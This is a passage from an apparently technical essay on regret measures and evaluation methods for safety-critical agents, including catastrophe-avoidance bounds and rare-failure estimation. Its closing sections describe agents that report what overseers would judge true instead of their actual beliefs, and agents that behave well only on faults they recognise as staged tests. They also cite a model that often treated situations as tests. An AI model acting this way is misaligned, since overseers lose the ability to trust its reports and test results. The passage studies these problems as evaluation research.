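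To tell us about safety-critical behaviour, a measure should cover the cases where harm occurs, be achievable by real agents, be possible to check, and give good scores only to agents that distinguish danger from safety. Each of the four measures fails at least one of these tests.

| Measure | Covers the harm? | Can real agents meet it? | Can anyone check it? | Forces enough structure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
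| Expected regret | Only in proportion to its frequency | Yes | Yes, by random sampling | For common cases |
| Worst-case regret | Yes, if the set includes it as a separate case | Rarely, if the set is large | Only for a short list of cases | Yes, for every danger in the set |
| Guaranteed share of the optimum | Yes, even where the benchmark nearly always fails | Rarely | Not where success is very rare | Yes, and sometimes a record of the past |
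| Log-loss gap | In proportion to its frequency, unless the predictor rules it out | Yes | Only if the lowest possible loss is known | For common distinctions |

For all four measures, an evaluator also has to know how well the benchmark would do. This can be hard to work out, but it is often easy when measuring safety failures, because the benchmark almost never fails. The agent's regret is then nearly equal to its failure rate.

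### When an average is enough

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* makes the best case for using averages. It calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

In the formal version, U(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y now and is aligned from then on, meaning that it acts as people want. The largest difference that any single output can make to this utility is ρ, and k is the number of steps before the system can learn from a decision. Over T steps, the system's total utility should fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

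ρ · k · √T

The allowed loss per decision is proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If k is 100 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the allowed loss per decision is 10% of ρ over a million decisions and 1% over 100 million.

Unfamiliar inputs are much less of a problem in this setting. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers can retrain it on the new inputs before the losses add up to much. They can train on difficult cases as they arise, so they don't have to anticipate them.

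Christiano's definition also counts irreversible losses, unlike the long-run standards of Lattimore and Hutter. U(y) includes all later consequences, so if a decision does permanent damage, the whole loss counts when the system makes that decision. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be as large as the total value at stake and the bound would be useless.

The √T bound is a theorem for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method, when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, and Christiano gives only heuristic reasons to expect a similar bound for them.

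A situation can be dangerous even when each decision in it has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong if people didn't understand what the steps added up to. An average score would reveal the problem only if evaluators scored each step correctly.

For the controller with the fault sensor, the right measure therefore depends on what a missed fault does. If the fault spoils one batch of goods and engineers can then adjust the controller, an average regret of 0.0001 is a fair summary of the controller's performance. If it destroys the factory, the average leaves out what matters most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own AI models, also uses different arguments for reversible and irreversible threats.

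### When one error is final

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. This is the best argument for a uniform bound, which holds in every case. Such a bound covers a dangerous state however rare it is, without anyone having to know how often it occurs. It also holds against an opponent who looks for the agent's weak points, as KataGo's opponents did.

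Even a uniform bound may be too weak if the agent makes many decisions, since a tiny risk in each can add up to near-certain catastrophe.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply payoffs instead of adding them. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The benchmark is a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI system, and the agent may ask what the mentor would do. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The aim is to make total regret approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of them.

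Suppose an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1/t in round t, starting from round 2. After a million rounds, its average chance per round is about 0.000013 and still falling. But its chance of having avoided catastrophe is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which comes to one in a million. If the chance in round t were 1/t² instead, the agent would have a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

The important change is from average risk to total risk. With a perfectly safe mentor, the agent's overall chance of catastrophe is at most the sum of its chances in each round, so keeping that sum close to zero is enough. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound when payoffs are added instead of multiplied, but the product has the advantage of giving the probability of survival directly. One round in which catastrophe is certain reduces the product to zero but lowers the average payoff over 10,000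 rounds by only 0.0001.

### What a bound on total risk forces

Keeping total risk low can require an agent to have far more information than keeping average risk low, as an example from Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper shows. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one does not reveal the safe action in any other section. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges.

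Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, or 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent with no information about any section guesses wrong about half the time, so its average risk over a million rounds is 0.0000125 per round. An agent with an average risk of 0.00001 therefore needs to know the safe action in only about a fifth of the sections. To have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the same million rounds, an agent must know the safe action in all but about 8 of the 10,000.

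Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that safety is impossible in general for an agent that rarely asks for help. If the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, though the mentor never does.

The result is more encouraging if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, and if the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm then mostly follows a standard learning method, which limits the number of mistakes. It asks for help when an input is too far from every earlier one for which the mentor recommended the planned action, which limits the harm from each mistake. The total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero.

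They may do so very slowly. If a single number describes each input, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound allows the algorithm to ask for help in about 10% of a million rounds and have a regret of about 0.01. With ten numbers per input, those figures rise to 72% and about 0.5. The bound could be too pessimistic for many real problems, but it offers little assurance about agents with complicated inputs.

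A measure that counts only catastrophes can also fail to require anything of the agent's internals. A controller that always shuts its machine down never misses a fault, and it doesn't need the sensor. The evaluator must therefore penalize excessive caution as well.

The 2025 paper requires the agent to earn high reward in worlds where some actions are irreversible. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and then follow their own paths, so the regret includes any reward the agent loses in a trap. Regret measured against the best policy from the start also includes this loss. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, an agent can make both its average regret and how often it asks questions approach zero.

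### Averaging over the worst cases

An evaluator can also choose a measure between the average and the worst case, such as tail-average regret, which is the average regret over the worst fraction α of cases. When α is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks toward 0, it approaches worst-case regret.

Suppose the tail-average regret is at most ε, and take any set of cases with probability p. If p is at least α, the average regret in the set is at most ε, because no set of that size can be worse on average than the worst share α. If p is smaller than α, add other cases to the set until their total probability is α. The average regret over the enlarged set is at most ε, so its total contribution is at most αε. Regret is never negative, so the original set contributes no more than that. Therefore

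average regret within the set ≤ ε if p ≥ α

average regret within the set ≤ αε/p if p < α

The earlier limit of ε/p is the case α = 1. For rare sets, averaging over the worst 1% makes the guarantee a hundred times stronger for the same ε.

In the fault example, the faults make up one hundredth of the worst 1% of cases, so a controller that always continues has a tail-average regret of 0.01, the lowest possible for any controller that ignores the sensor.

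| Share of cases averaged | Regret below which the controller must read the sensor | Regret that proves it catches nine faults in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Worst 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The evaluator doesn't have to identify the danger in advance, because the worst cases are whichever ones the agent handles worst, but the tests still have to include it. If faults appear in the tests only at their natural rate, an evaluator needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one, whatever α is.

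The measure also counts all errors equally. When α is 0.01, a controller that catches every fault but raises a false alarm in 1% of decisions has a tail-average regret of 1, a hundred times that of a controller that misses every fault.

### Tail risk and memory

The tail average of a run's total cost is called average value at risk. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed that a policy that minimizes it may need to track the cost so far. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) therefore adds the accumulated cost and the current stage to the state, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds the accumulated cost. In *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, Uğurlu (2015) likewise obtains an optimal policy with a fixed rule only after redefining the state.

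In a small example, an agent first incurs a cost of 0 or 10, with equal probability. It must then choose between a guaranteed cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble costs 2 on average, so an agent that minimizes expected cost always gambles and doesn't need to remember the first cost.

Now suppose the aim is to minimize the average over the worst half of runs.

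| Rule for the second choice | Average cost of the worst half of runs |
|---|---|
| Always gamble | 13 |
| Always take the certain cost | 13 |
| Gamble after 10, take the certain cost after 0 | 12 |
| Gamble after 0, take the certain cost after 10 | 13.7 |

An agent that forgets the first cost can't get below 13, even by randomizing, so an agent that gets a lower figure must remember that cost. If the first cost is 10, the run is already in the worst half, and the agent should take the option with the lower average cost. If the first cost is 0, the agent should avoid a loss that would put the run in the worst half.

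Under this measure, the agent must keep a record of past costs, which may contain no information about any danger ahead. The resulting behaviour may also be unwelcome in a safety-critical system, since here the agent gambles only after a bad start.

### Weighting errors by their harm

Stakes-weighted regret gives each case a weight w(c) that reflects how harmful an error there would be:

Stakes-weighted regret = Σ μ(c) · w(c) · [B(c) − V(c)]

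Suppose a missed fault is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. If we count a false alarm as 1, a controller that ignores the sensor and shuts down with probability q has a weighted regret of

0.9999q + 0.0001 × 10,000 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.0001q

Without the sensor, a controller can't get its weighted regret noticeably below 1, whatever q is. A controller with a weighted regret of 0.1 must catch at least nine faults in ten.

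The weights also raise the largest possible regret from 1 to about 2. Dividing the new threshold by 2 gives 0.5, the same as the threshold for worst-case regret. An evaluator would get the same result by causing a fault in half of the tests and weighting all errors equally.

Stakes also determine which probabilities an agent has to distinguish. Suppose the sensor is less reliable and gives only two readings, equally often. The chance of a fault is 1 in 1,000 after a high reading and 1 in 100,000 after a low one. If all errors count equally, continuing is right after both readings, so the agent can ignore the difference. If a missed fault is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the expected loss from continuing is equivalent to 10 false alarms after a high reading and 0.1 after a low one, while the expected loss from shutting down is about 1 in both cases. The agent must now treat the readings differently,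 or its weighted regret will be at least 0.45.

Fair bets would never reveal whether an agent knows this difference, because both probabilities are far below one half. Stakes-weighted regret tests the agent's knowledge at the probabilities where a precaution becomes worthwhile. Sharan and colleagues' idea of giving rarer observations more weight also changes what counts, but rarity is only a rough guide to harm.

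The drawback is that someone has to identify the danger and estimate how bad it is. A danger that nobody thought of gets no extra weight. If the evaluator thinks a missed fault is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the level that forces use of the sensor falls from about 1 to 0.01.

For a known danger, stakes-weighted regret does best on the four tests. It gives the danger a large weight without requiring the agent to be nearly perfect in every harmless case. An evaluator can estimate this regret by staging the danger often, and a good score then proves that the agent responds to the danger. A tail average or a uniform bound over a broad set may cover an unknown danger, but only if the tests or the set happen to include it.

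### Estimating failures too rare to observe

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million independent tests without a failure.

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating probabilities instead of recording only whether a failure occurred. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they tried to forecast how high the top probabilities would be in a much larger set of queries.

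Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, offers a way to extrapolate to rarer queries. If Q is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then −ln Q falls by a roughly constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. Then −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Continuing the pattern gives 6.1 for one query in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which are elicitation probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A developer who saw no failure in 1,000 queries could still expect some in a large deployment.

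Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of this kind, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling enough full answers would have taken too much compute. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from an altered model and correcting for how likely each answer is in the original. If the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each of them is 5,000 times less likely in the original, the original's failure rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.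 Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, while 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

They then used such estimates to predict failures on other queries. They applied the formula for repeated uses, with p as the share of tested queries whose failure rate is above some threshold and N as the number of new queries. Their predictions were accurate when they used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest failure rates in the rest. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so the new queries were probably other versions of requests already tested.

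Both methods assume that the queries in real use resemble those in the tests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model. Their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, far less than the increase from a typical evaluation to real use.

### Asking, staging and being recognized

Asking an agent directly what it knows about a danger may not settle the matter, although it would be easier. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if developers train an agent only by giving feedback on its behaviour, they can't be certain it will honestly report its beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct.

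One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that answers questions about temperature, rain and sunshine. The developers can check its answers about temperature and rain but have no measurements of sunshine. The agent might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both kinds of agent can get perfect feedback in training and still differ on questions the developers can't check.

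The theorem applies even to agents that act optimally under every change to their environment. By Richens and Everitt's earlier result, such agents must contain an accurate causal model in almost all environments. An agent can therefore have the required model without reporting it honestly. In necessity theorems, what the agent knows is inferred from its choices, so an evaluator may learn more by staging a fault and watching what the agent does than by asking it.

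An agent may respond differently to a fault it recognizes as staged than to a real one. Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of staged faults as tests and responds correctly to all of them, but misses half of the faults it believes to be real. It misses 5% of faults in testing and 50% in use. By the ε/p bound, its failure rate in the tests it doesn't recognize can be up to ten times the average. If it recognizes every test, the results put no limit on its behaviour in use.

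*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found that in 43% of transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made.

More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Stakes-weighted testing may be especially vulnerable, because a system that meets a fault in every second test has good reason to suspect that the faults are staged. An evaluator can reduce this problem by hiding a few staged faults among many ordinary decisions, but then needs many more tests to see the same number of faults.
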